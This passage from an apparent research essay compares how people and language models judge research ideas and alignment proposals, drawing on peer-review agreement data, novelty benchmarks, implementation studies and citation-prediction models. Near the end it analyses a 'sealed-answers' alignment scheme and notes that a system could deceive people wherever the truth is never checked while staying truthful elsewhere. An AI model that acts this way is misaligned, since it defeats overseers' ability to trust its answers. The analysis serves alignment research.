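However, the procedure does not measure novelty. None of the seven dimensions covers it, and under the rubric a critique is no weaker because the rater already knew it. Unless the organisers added a penalty for repetition, a writer could earn a high score by rewording the best existing critiques. An original critique would also be the hardest for the second model to score, because the three examples would offer the least guidance. Getting better at finding faults does not necessarily make someone better at writing proposals. The alignment prizes paid for proposals, and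 the students this procedure would identify might be better suited to judging proposals than to writing them.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The index combines LMCA, which makes up 60% of the score, with two tests that don't use human ratings of arguments. ACCoRD makes up 20% and tests whether a model's answers are consistent. For example, a model should never rate two claims as more likely to both be true than either one is on its own. The remaining 20% comes from DTBench, through 407 multiple-choice questions, each with a correct answer, about decisions that involve copies of the decision-maker or accurate predictions of its behaviour. The index leaves out another 130 DTBench questions about a model's attitudes to disputed problems, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

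On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on LMCA, 73.6 out of 100, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91, and tentatively expect models to start reaching it in about a year.

That limit comes from noise in the human ratings. According to Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, and the estimated ceiling is 85. Under the usual statistical assumptions, a correlation ceiling of 0.85 corresponds to a reliability of about 0.72 (0.85 squared). This reliability is high for opinions about philosophy, but it depends on the mix of good and bad critiques.

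Consistency checks could be useful for human judges too. If a judge prefers proposal A to B, B to C, and C to A, at least one of those preferences must be wrong, and an organiser can discover this without knowing which proposal is best. Passing such a check proves little, because a judge can be consistent and still get every comparison wrong.

### From a sound critique to a promising proposal

The sealed-answers proposal never explains how the system would come to care about the five-year grade. A critique that points this out should score high under LMCA's rubric, even if the proposer could easily fix the gap, because raters are told not to mark a critique down when it exposes an obvious but patchable loophole in an alignment technique.

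That rule gives critics proper credit for finding loopholes, but a high score does not distinguish a proposal that could be fixed in an afternoon from one that cannot be fixed.

A proposal may be worth some work even after a fatal critique. Under the invented estimates for sealed answers, a month of research was worthwhile even if the scheme had no chance of being right. A proposal that companies keep dated copies of their training instructions would attract only weak critiques, but hardly anyone would spend a year on it.

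Judges would also need a way to combine the ratings. Suppose two critiques each score 0.5 when their strength is multiplied by their centrality. Someone who began certain of the proposal should end up 50% confident in it if both critiques expose the same flaw, but closer to 25% if the flaws are unrelated. Judges can't tell which case applies from the separate ratings alone. The ratings also cover only the critiques that somebody has written.

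Cooper and colleagues assume that judging arguments helps people reach better conclusions, citing the observation that people usually reach philosophical conclusions by considering arguments. Their rating test does not measure whether it does. An organiser could test part of this by giving two panels the same proposals, giving only one panel rated critiques, and comparing how often the members of each panel agree on which proposal deserves a year of work. Higher agreement in the panel with critiques would show that the critiques had made its members' verdicts more alike, though the members might simply have adopted the raters' opinions.

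## How grant and conference reviewers score novelty

None of the alignment prizes had a second panel judge the same entries. Conferences and funding agencies have had separate panels judge the same papers and grant applications, in samples large enough to show how often independent experts agree. Some of their data also provide evidence on whether experts give new ideas lower scores.

### Two committees, one set of papers

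NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. In 2014 its programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the results. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, without telling the committees which papers were duplicated. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports those results.

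| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Only one accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Conflicts expected if both chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |

Committees that reject most papers will agree on many rejections by chance, so a conflict rate of 23% understates how much their judgments differ. In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 2021 figure also counts 118 papers as agreements even though their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the conflict rate is 26.6%.

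The committees agreed even less about the best papers. In 2021 one committee chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but they had only three papers in common. Choosing at random would have produced about one shared paper. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. The AI Alignment Awards, which gave prizes to about 6% of entries, were much more selective than NeurIPS.

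The organisers asked the people who had overseen the conflicting reviews what had gone wrong. About half the answers described a borderline paper, and only 7% said the other committee was right. In some cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or close prior work. When only one committee found the prior work, the two could judge the same paper's novelty differently.

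These experiments are expensive, so *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimated the conflict rate from public scores at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. Huang fitted a statistical model to the scores from 2017 to 2025 and used it to simulate a second committee. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend over time. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment, it predicted conflicts on 21.9% of papers, but the actual figure was 26.6%, so the true ICLR rate may be higher than these estimates.

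### Which scores predicted citations

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citation counts of the 414 accepted papers. Reviewers had given each paper a quality score and a confidence score. They had also answered whether it was "very different, original, or otherwise potentially impactful", the closest thing in the experiment to a rating of novelty and promise.

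| Score | Correlation between the two committees | Correlation with later citations |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Originality or potential impact | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 0.39 | 0.25 |

The committees agreed most about quality, but their quality scores barely predicted citations. Scores for originality and impact predicted citations slightly better, although the committees agreed on them much less. An organiser who kept only the questions on which judges agreed would have dropped better predictors of citations. Even so, a correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that the confidence score predicted citations best because reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, which other researchers also find easier to cite.

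The result for quality arose partly because the committees had already accepted all these papers, mostly for their high quality scores. Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers and found a correlation of 0.22 between quality scores and citations. They conclude that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than at ranking strong ones. If citations are any guide, reviewers still made some large mistakes. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

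### Why reviewers of US health grants seemed not to agree at all

In 2018 Pier and colleagues reported an experiment in which 43 reviewers scored 25 real applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), producing 83 reviews in total. The estimated reliability was zero, meaning that reviewers of the same application agreed no more closely than reviewers of different applications.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (*When zero may not be zero*, 2021) point out that the NIH had funded all 25 applications. Reliability is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications rather than disagreement between reviewers, so it falls when the applications are similar in quality. Suppose that, across all applications, real differences contribute 1 unit of variation and reviewer disagreement contributes 2, which makes reliability 1/3. If real differences among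 the best applications contribute only 0.1, reliability falls to about 0.05, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

In a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications, Erosheva and colleagues found a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer's score and 0.61 for the average of three. When they kept only the top-scoring two-thirds, the estimate fell to zero. This probably exaggerates the effect, because they used the same scores to choose the top applications and to measure agreement about them. But removing weaker applications does lower reliability, and this also applies to the filtered proposals in the TASTE study.

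Discussion helped reviewers agree within a panel, but not across panels. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.08 before panels discussed the applications, and afterward it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them. The pairs of researchers in TASTE showed a milder version of this, since their overall agreement with the other pair fell slightly after they talked.

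*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study from Norway, covers 134,991 reviews from four funders. At the three smaller funders, the reliability of a single reviewer ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. The researchers estimate that each application would need 8 to 14 reviewers for their average score to reach a reliability of 0.75, a common standard for "good". Specialists in an application's topic disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, though the researchers had expected them to agree more. Very little of the variation in disagreement came from reviewers who habitually differed from the others, so replacing those reviewers would not help much.

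The next table converts these results to pairwise agreement, assuming that scores follow a bell curve, so that they can be compared with the agreement between researchers in TASTE. The NeurIPS row starts from the correlation between the two committees' average scores before discussion (0.575) and removes the effect of averaging four reviewers' scores, the usual number according to Huang. The last row works backwards from the 53% agreement in TASTE.

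| Judges | Reliability of one judge | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| NIH reviewers, all applications | 0.34 | 61% |
| Norwegian reviewers, three smaller funders | 0.18 to 0.29 | 56% to 59% |
| NeurIPS reviewers, 2021 | about 0.25 | 58% |
| TASTE researchers, before discussion | about 0.09 | 53% |

Reviewers who read full papers or applications, which span a much wider range of quality, agree on only about six pairs in ten. By that standard, the researchers in TASTE were not unusually bad judges.

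### Do experts mark new ideas down?

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) used a grant competition at a leading research university to study how reviewers score novelty (*Looking across and looking beyond the knowledge frontier*). They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 medical research proposals to each of 142 evaluators, which produced 2,130 scores.

To measure novelty, the team described each proposal with keywords from the standard vocabulary that librarians use to index medical papers, then calculated the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in an earlier paper. A proposal with four keywords has six pairs, so if three are new, its novelty is 50%. This measures newness to the literature, regardless of what any evaluator has read. The team also compared each proposal's keywords with those of each evaluator's publications to see how close the proposal was to the evaluator's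 field.

Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and also to proposals close to their own field. Boudreau and colleagues attribute this pattern to the limits of what people can take in. In their account, specialists notice more faults in familiar work, and everyone has trouble appreciating an idea far from existing knowledge. They argue that the pattern does not look like self-interest or random error.

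The evidence about evaluators' closeness to a proposal's field is stronger than the evidence about novelty. Each proposal was read by about 14 randomly assigned evaluators, some from nearby fields and some from distant ones. If the nearby evaluators gave the same proposal lower scores, its quality cannot be the reason. But a proposal's novelty was the same for all its evaluators, so random assignment cannot rule out that proposals with unusual combinations of keywords were worse on average.

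A study of journals suggests the opposite. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) examined about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in biology and physics. They treated a manuscript as novel if its reference list combined journals that authors seldom cite together. The acceptance rate was 6.5 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth of manuscripts than for the least novel fifth. Manuscripts whose references were mostly conventional also did better, so the manuscripts most likely to be accepted added a few unusual combinations to a mostly conventional reference list.

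Both findings can be right, because the studies differ in at least three ways:

- The evaluators in the grant competition read plans, while the journals' reviewers read finished work. A strange idea is a risk in a plan, but a manuscript can include results showing that the idea worked. Authors whose strange ideas failed may never have submitted anything.
- The grant study measured individual evaluators' scores, while the journal study measured editors' decisions. Editors favoured novel manuscripts even when reviewers' recommendations were the same, so reviewers may have been cooler towards novelty than the acceptance rates suggest.
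- A new pair of medical keywords and an unusual pair of cited journals are different things. A paper can cite an odd mixture of journals without proposing anything that would surprise a specialist.

A conceptual alignment proposal is more like a grant proposal than a conference paper, since it has no results to reassure a sceptical judge. This is a reason to expect judges to penalise very unfamiliar ideas somewhat. However, alignment prizes often ask for new ideas, and the researchers in TASTE seemed to prefer newer proposals.

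### Checking novelty against the literature

A computer can search far more papers than any judge has read. Two recent projects tested whether language models can use the results of such searches to judge novelty soundly.

In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) built RINoBench, a benchmark of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. They used papers because earlier projects that asked experts to write and rate ideas, including some that compared these with ideas from language models, had produced only about 50 human ideas each. They kept only papers whose reviewers had given novelty scores within one point of each other. A model reads a summary of the idea and the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers, then scores the idea's novelty from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel) and explains why.

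The models' explanations used many of the same arguments as the reviewers', but their novelty scores were poor. The main measure runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to each of the five possible scores. The best model, GPT-5, reached 17.2, while choosing scores at random would give about 18.5. GPT-5 was wrong by 0.93 points on average, compared with 0.86 for answering 3 every time. None of the seven models correctly identified any of the ideas that were not novel.

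The benchmark may partly explain the poor results. The reviewers rated "novelty and significance" together, so an original but unimportant paper could get a low score. Schopf and Färber averaged those ratings and converted them to a new five-point scale, whose descriptions the reviewers never saw. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

The second project had better results with a more elaborate system. Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond “Not Novel Enough”*, tested it on 182 submissions to ICLR 2025. The system works in four steps:

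1. It collects the papers that the submission cites and searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for others.
2. It selects the 20 most relevant papers.
3. It compares each contribution that the authors claim with the closest earlier work.
4. It writes a short assessment with references.

The system agreed with a reviewer's conclusion about novelty in 75.3% of cases, while two reviewers of the same paper agreed in 62.8%. Afzal and colleagues suggest that reviewers often looked at different aspects of a paper, such as its method or its application, while the system considered all of these aspects and could partly match each reviewer.

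The 75.3% may be inflated, because the team had studied the same 182 papers when it designed the system's instructions. A single model, GPT-4.1, also ran the system, summarised the reviewers' opinions and decided whether the two matched, so it may have favoured its own phrasing. In a small check with three doctoral students, the system's assessments beat the human ones in 36% of comparisons and tied in 41%, which suggests that they were at least respectable. But the system was much more likely to be too generous than too harsh, which is a serious fault in a novelty check, whose main purpose is to catch ideas that are not new.

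### What a search would miss in alignment

Much of the prior work on alignment consists of forum posts, comments and informal documents. If someone proposed the sealed-answers scheme years ago in a comment, under a name like "delayed grading", a Semantic Scholar search would probably not find it. Schopf and Färber excluded ideas if they could retrieve fewer than five related papers, so RINoBench provides little evidence of how models would do on topics that academic databases cover badly.

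The system for ICLR submissions also relies heavily on the references in each submission. In a test on 100 submissions, keyword search alone found only about a third of the ten papers that the full method ranked highest. A newcomer who reinvents an old idea has no reason to cite the post that contains it, so the method probably works worst for newcomers, the people the AI Alignment Awards most wanted to attract.

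Organisers could improve the search by adding an archive of forum posts, but it would still miss private documents and conversations. Many posts are also hard to search because they have no abstract and mention several ideas in passing. Judges can read any precedent the search finds and decide whether it is the same idea. They should not take an empty result as proof that the idea is new, since the precedent may be somewhere the search did not look.

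### How much agreement to expect about alignment proposals

Any estimate of how much judges agree on conceptual alignment proposals is an inference from these other fields. Some features of alignment contests should raise agreement. Open contests attract entries of widely varying quality, and judges from a small community have often read the same essays. When a contest publishes a list of objections, as the ELK prize did, judges can check entries against it.

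Other features should lower agreement. A conceptual proposal usually lacks the proofs and experimental results that NeurIPS reviewers can examine. In the Norwegian data, reviewers disagreed most in the humanities and least in mathematics and the natural sciences, which fits this expectation. But the gap was modest, and Hesselberg and colleagues note that an earlier Austrian study found higher reliability in the humanities than in the biosciences. Agreement should also fall once judges have removed the weak entries and must choose a few winners from a shortlist.

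Judges will probably agree less on novelty than on overall quality, as reviewers did at NeurIPS in 2014, because each has read a different part of a scattered literature. A reasonable guess is that two judges working independently would put 55–60% of pairs from an open contest in the same order, and that on a shortlist they would agree little more often than the researchers in TASTE did.

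## Research ideas that were rated first and carried out afterwards

Two panels can agree and both be wrong, so carrying the ideas out is a stronger check. In 2024, Chenglei Si, a researcher at Stanford University, and two colleagues had experts rate short written ideas for research on language models. They then paid other researchers to carry out some of these ideas and had new reviewers rate the finished projects. All the ideas were empirical, and only six of the finished projects concerned safety.

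### The first ratings

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared ideas from people with ideas from a language model. They asked 49 language-processing researchers, mostly doctoral students, to each write one idea for a new prompting method, which changes a model's instructions but not the model itself. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 rough ideas on each of seven topics, but only about 200 per topic were distinct. The model ranked these, and the team took 49 from the top of its ranking. Si also picked 49 from the same pool by hand, and the two sets overlapped.

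A language model rewrote all the ideas in one format and tone to hide their sources. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the two kinds apart were right half the time. Then 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews, spending about half an hour on each and scoring the ideas from 1 to 10.

| Average score | Experts' ideas | Model's ideas, ranked by the model | Model's ideas, picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
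| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The model's ideas were rated more novel than the experts' ideas, and this difference held up in every statistical test. They were also rated more exciting, though that result was less robust, and slightly less feasible, which could easily be chance. The experts probably didn't submit their best ideas, since 37 of the 49 thought of theirs during the study.

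Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with their scores for feasibility (0.10).

To measure agreement, Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's ratings to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked these against the other half's ratings. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same measure gives 66.0% for the 2021 NeurIPS experiment and 71.9% for papers on language models submitted to ICLR in 2024. Conference reviewers have results to read, which probably explains much of the difference. Still, 56.1% is low, because the measure covers only the highest- and lowest-rated ideas, where agreement should be easiest.

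### A hundred hours on each idea

In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) gave each researcher a random idea from a topic they knew. The researchers could change details such as the choice of test data, but not the method. Forty-three of them finished, 19 working on an expert's idea and 24 on one of the model's. They spent an average of 103 hours each, and each handed in code and a four-page paper. A new group of 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews.

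| Average score | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The scores for the model's ideas fell by between one and two points on every measure, while those for the experts' ideas fell only on the overall score. The experts' ideas scored higher in the end, but with 43 projects that difference could be chance. The larger drop for the model's ideas is much harder to explain by chance.

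Some of the fall was still probably luck. For expected effectiveness, the 24 model ideas in the second study had started about half a point above the average model idea, and the 19 expert ideas had started 0.3 below the average expert idea. With new judges, each group's scores would tend to move back towards that group's average. If the calculation starts from the averages in the first table, model ideas lose about 1 point more than expert ideas on effectiveness, instead of 1.8 points more.

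The novelty scores are harder to explain this way, because the model's ideas in the second study had started close to the average for all its ideas. Running an experiment does not make an idea less novel, yet the model's ideas scored a full point lower on novelty after a researcher had worked on them and described them in a paper, while the experts' ideas scored no lower. One plausible reason is that the original wording had made the model's ideas sound more novel. The rewriting in the first study evened out the tone but kept the invented names, and the model's ideas had titles like "Conceptual Pivot Prompting", while one of the experts' was called "Abstaining With Multilingual Knowledge".

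An idea's overall score before it was carried out barely predicted its score afterwards, which matters to anyone choosing between proposals. The correlation between the two scores was 0.16 for the experts' ideas and −0.09 for the model's. The model's ideas that were rated more exciting at first tended to be rated less exciting afterwards (a correlation of −0.32).

With so few projects, the true correlation could be above 0.5 for the experts' ideas and about 0.3 for the model's. Noise in the ratings also lowers the measured correlation. If a single review had a reliability of 0.2 in the first round and 0.25 in the second, and each idea got three reviews and then four, the scores would correlate at only about 0.5 even if both rounds measured exactly the same quality. So the study does not prove that experts can't recognise a promising idea, but the first scores were no detectable help in picking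 the projects that turned out well.

### What the written ideas had hidden

Many first-round reviewers scored ideas as if they would work. One wrote that an idea for reducing bias would deserve a place at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but that the method might well be ineffective. That reviewer was judging how valuable a success would be and had no way to estimate its probability. In the second round, nearly all the reviewers considered whether the method had worked. One project received a low score because its method did little better than simply asking the model to be empathetic.

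The attempt to run the experiments exposed other problems:

- One of the model's proposals relied on a dataset that did not exist. Another named two datasets that lacked the information its experiment needed.
- Six of the model's proposals called for people to judge the outputs, which was too slow and expensive, so the researchers used automatic scoring. In one case, a first-round reviewer had singled out the planned study with native speakers as a possible major contribution. A second-round reviewer then criticised the project for having no human evaluation.
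- Reviewers noticed missing comparisons with established methods, unusual measures of success and high computing costs, which first-round reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

Ambitious plans seem to have raised the ratings of the model's proposals on paper and lowered them once somebody had to carry the plans out. But leaving out the six proposals with human judges did not change the main result. The first ratings seem to have partly reflected how an idea reads, including how fresh its vocabulary is, how thorough its plan looks and how much good it would do if it worked.

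Careless work on the model's ideas is a less likely explanation, because the second reviewers gave both groups almost identical scores for faithfulness to the original idea and for code quality. But only one person tried each idea, so the result for any single idea could still reflect that person's work. *IdeaScientist (2026)* objects more generally that judging ideas by execution is expensive and mixes the quality of an idea with the skill of whoever implements it.

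### Old methods under new names

One of the model's proposals from the first study was called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification". It would estimate how far to trust a model's answer by having the model solve a problem several times, comparing the solutions in pairs, and building a "resonance graph" of how well they support each other. All three reviewers gave it 6 for novelty, meaning reasonably novel. One looked for earlier work with the same idea and found none. The other two named similar methods but thought the proposal went further.

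Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, traced the proposal to a 2023 paper. Every step of the proposal matched a step in that paper, where the resonance graph was called a weighted adjacency matrix. The researchers who wrote the 2023 paper confirmed the match.

Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to examine 50 model-written proposals and papers. Gupta and Pruthi had generated 36 new proposals with Si's published code, and the rest were examples that other researchers had already made public. They told the experts to assume that each document contained copied work and to look for the source. The experts found that 12 of the 50 (24%) closely matched earlier methods or borrowed a large part of them without credit, and the researchers behind those methods agreed. Including cases where those researchers could not be reached, the total was 18 (36%).

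An ordinary reviewer can miss such a source even after a search, because the reviewer searches for the proposal's own terms and the earlier paper does not use them. The reviewer also recalls a few related methods and sees that the proposal differs from them, which is enough to complete the review form. Someone whose only job is to find the source has a reason to keep looking and to ask what the proposal would be called without its new vocabulary.

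Software also has difficulty detecting proposals that copy published work. Gupta and Pruthi used a model to disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. Two models recognised about 89% of the disguised papers when given the original for comparison. When they had to find the original through an academic search engine, one detected 51% and the other 69%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected none of the 36 it was tested on.

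The 24% figure may be too high, because people who expect copying may see it too readily. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered the similarity score by two or more points out of five. The experts did not search for the sources of any human proposals, so the figure cannot show that models copy more than people do. Si's team had thrown out one of the first 50 expert-written ideas because it was essentially a paraphrase of a published abstract.

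Conceptual alignment proposals are probably at least as exposed to unnoticed reuse of earlier work, because they seldom name a dataset or algorithm that a search could match. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that models used in theoretical fields recycle ideas and proofs without citing them, but it does not measure how often this happens. A prize could give one judge the separate job of restating each shortlisted proposal in plain words and searching for precedents. Leaving the final verdict to a language model would be risky. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found that model judges rated model-written research questions as highly novel, while experts preferred the questions behind real papers.

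### Predicting which idea will do better

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked a narrower question with a definite answer. They took pairs of competing methods from published papers, removed the results, and asked which method had done better on most of the paper's tests. Twenty-five experts, five per topic, judged 45 pairs in natural language processing, spending about nine minutes on each.

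| Who predicted | Correct, out of 45 pairs |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 60.0% |
| GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to search papers | 64.4% |

The model was right on seven more pairs than the majority vote, which is suggestive but not conclusive. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, it was right 77% of the time, up from about 52% before training. The experts also tended to choose the more mathematically complex method when it was the worse one.

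The experts agreed with their own majority 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would do so 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards the majority. The 75.1% corresponds to two experts choosing the same method in roughly 55% to 63% of pairs, about as often as grant reviewers put two applications in the same order. This agreement was modest, and the experts' choices showed no sign of accuracy when compared with the right answers.

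Wen and colleagues also tested their system on the projects from Si's second study, which were unpublished. In 21 of 33 cases, it correctly predicted whether a new method would beat the standard one. Random guessing would get at least 21 right about one time in twelve.

Models have improved at such predictions since then. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation (2026)* reports that specially trained small models can match or beat leading general ones. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five leading models with no special training to predict the effect of 269 changes to machine-learning programs. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of them, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the results. It had more information than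 Wen's experts because it saw the code and the current score. The team had also asked for half the changes to make the program worse, which may have made the direction easier to guess.

Bansal and colleagues also checked how much an idea's results depend on who implements it. Two models each carried out the same 66 ideas and got nearly the same results on 58. The exceptions included ideas that left important choices open, so a vague proposal may need several people to try it.

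Judging a whole research plan seems harder for models than predicting a score. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the results from 1,099 conference submissions and asked 12 models whether each plan could properly test its hypothesis. The models approved 74% of the plans that the original reviewers had considered unsound. Instructions to be strict mostly made the models harsher rather than better at telling sound plans from unsound ones. They then approved only 20% of the unsound plans, but also only 36% of the sound ones.

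When a computer can run the experiments, researchers can test hundreds of ideas directly instead of predicting which will work. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* and used the results to train a model to propose better ideas. The model's ideas improved on average, but its best idea did not, because the model settled on a few simple ones that were easy to implement. A programme that rewarded students for the average result of their ideas might also teach them to be cautious.

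### Carrying out a conceptual proposal

For an empirical idea, a literature search can sometimes replace part of the experiment. *ScholarEval* (Moussa, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits an idea into its methods and looks for earlier studies where each one succeeded or failed. Conceptual alignment has few recorded successes or failures to search, but a researcher can still spend a hundred hours on a conceptual proposal and find things that its first readers missed.

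One way to judge a proposal is to formalise it. In the sealed-answers proposal, a company seals one answer in a hundred and grades it five years later. Suppose that a convincing falsehood earns *b* more reward than the truth when people grade it now, and receives a penalty of *L* if the company seals it and later exposes it. The falsehood has an expected gain of 0.99*b* and an expected penalty of 0.01*L*, so honesty has the higher expected reward only if *L* is more than 99 times *b*. If the system gives a penalty five years away half the weight of one today, *L* must be more than 198 times *b*. If it gives that penalty no weight, no penalty is large enough. The size of the penalty does not appear in the original argument, and a judge could easily approve the proposal without asking about it.

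A researcher could also derive consequences that the proposer did not state. The ELK objections show that the scheme fails when the truth never comes out. It also follows that a system able to recognise such cases can mislead people there, where they have no other way to check, and be truthful everywhere else. This makes the scheme worth much less, though it doesn't refute it. *Tree-of-Ideas (2026)* describes a scoring guide that gives credit for this kind of work before any experiment, by separating claims derived from named earlier research from unsupported speculation. Judges would have to check that a derivation is both valid and important, since impressive mathematics misled Wen's experts.

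Surviving a year of criticism is a weaker test unless somebody is paid to criticise, because most proposals would survive if nobody read them. Thornley's shutdown proposal attracted serious objections partly because it had won a prize, so a rejected essay with no known flaws is not necessarily stronger. Organisers would need to have capable critics spend a similar number of hours on each proposal and record what the critics tried.

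Si's design would suit all three kinds of work. One panel would score the proposals, and each researcher would then carry out one assigned at random, so some low-scoring proposals would be tested too. A second panel would judge the results. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour, a $600 bonus per project and $50 per review, or about $123,000 for the 43 projects before computing costs. That is less than half of what the ELK contest paid in prizes, although experienced alignment researchers might expect more than $20 an hour.

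The second panel would still be giving opinions. Si's reviewers could see whether a method had outperformed competing methods, but this panel would have only a longer argument, a list of objections and perhaps a proof. It should therefore include people who do not share the first panel's views about how capable systems will behave.

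## Citations and later papers as substitutes for ground truth

Testing an idea by carrying it out can take a hundred hours. It takes less work to wait and treat citations, or acceptance by a leading journal, as the right answer against which to score earlier judgements. Cortes and Lawrence did this when they compared conference reviewers' scores with citations seven years later. Several teams have since used such proxy outcomes to test the research taste of AI models, and two have trained models to propose ideas that should score well on them.

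The sealed-answers scheme also requires waiting, but the wait is for the truth to be revealed, whereas a proxy outcome may provide only later opinions from more people.

### How quickly a paper collects citations

*TastyBench*, a research update posted on LessWrong in 2025, tests whether language models can predict citation velocity, the rate at which a paper collects citations. The team took 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, all with at least 20 citations, and kept the 38 that proposed new algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning. It ranked these by their average monthly citations over 15 months. A language model reduced each abstract to its core idea, leaving out the results, and other models then chose between two ideas at a time.

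Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the ranking badly, whether the team asked them which project to pursue or which paper had gained citations faster. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a later version of the post, adds that Gemini's ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the real one when it was given each paper's full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results. The team treats this as a rough lower bound for superhuman ability. With 38 papers at most, the true correlation could be from about 0.25 to 0.72, and no human researchers took the test. The team also required at least 20 citations, which removed the papers that had failed and makes the rest harder to rank.

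Citation velocity favours methods that many people can use at once, which the team considered an advantage. But suppose one paper receives 10 citations a month for 15 months and then none, while another receives 2 a month for 15 months and then 20 a month. At month 15, the first has five times the velocity, but the second catches up in total citations six months later. A conceptual proposal is more likely to resemble the second paper, because other researchers need time to work out what it implies. If its author published it as a forum post, citation databases may not include it.

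### Pairs of papers with many and few citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations to train one model to judge ideas and another to generate them. They built 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and publication date so that a paper could not rank higher just because it was older. In the main test, the more successful paper in each pair had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. This rule excludes pairs with closer counts, such as 100 and 60.

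The model, Scientific Judge, reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, reasons in writing, and predicts which paper has more citations. Training rewards it for correct predictions. In the test, a prediction counts only if the model picks the right paper in both orders, so guessing at random would score 25% and always choosing the first paper would score 0%. The smallest model's score rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, but much of that gain probably came from learning to ignore the order.

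Training raised a 4-billion-parameter version's score from 58.1% to 77.3%, and a 30-billion-parameter version reached 82.7%. GPT-5.4, a general model without this training, scored 81.6%. In March, Tong and colleagues had reported a lead of about five points over the best general model, but on an earlier version of the test and against older models.

The judge can be right for reasons unrelated to the quality of an idea. In one published example, it compared a system for extracting information from documents with Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5. It correctly chose the Gemini report, partly because Google's brand attracts attention. Tong and colleagues checked for this by pairing papers linked to the same university researcher and, separately, papers on similar topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points. So the judge had learned more than which names are famous, but it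 may also have learned which methods are fashionable and which abstracts sound important.

### Better ideas, or a better fit to the judge

The generating model, Scientific Thinker, reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. During training, it writes eight candidates for each paper. The 4-billion-parameter judge compares every pair, which takes 28 comparisons, and each candidate's reward is the fraction of the other seven that it beats. Training makes the model more likely to write candidates like those with high rewards.

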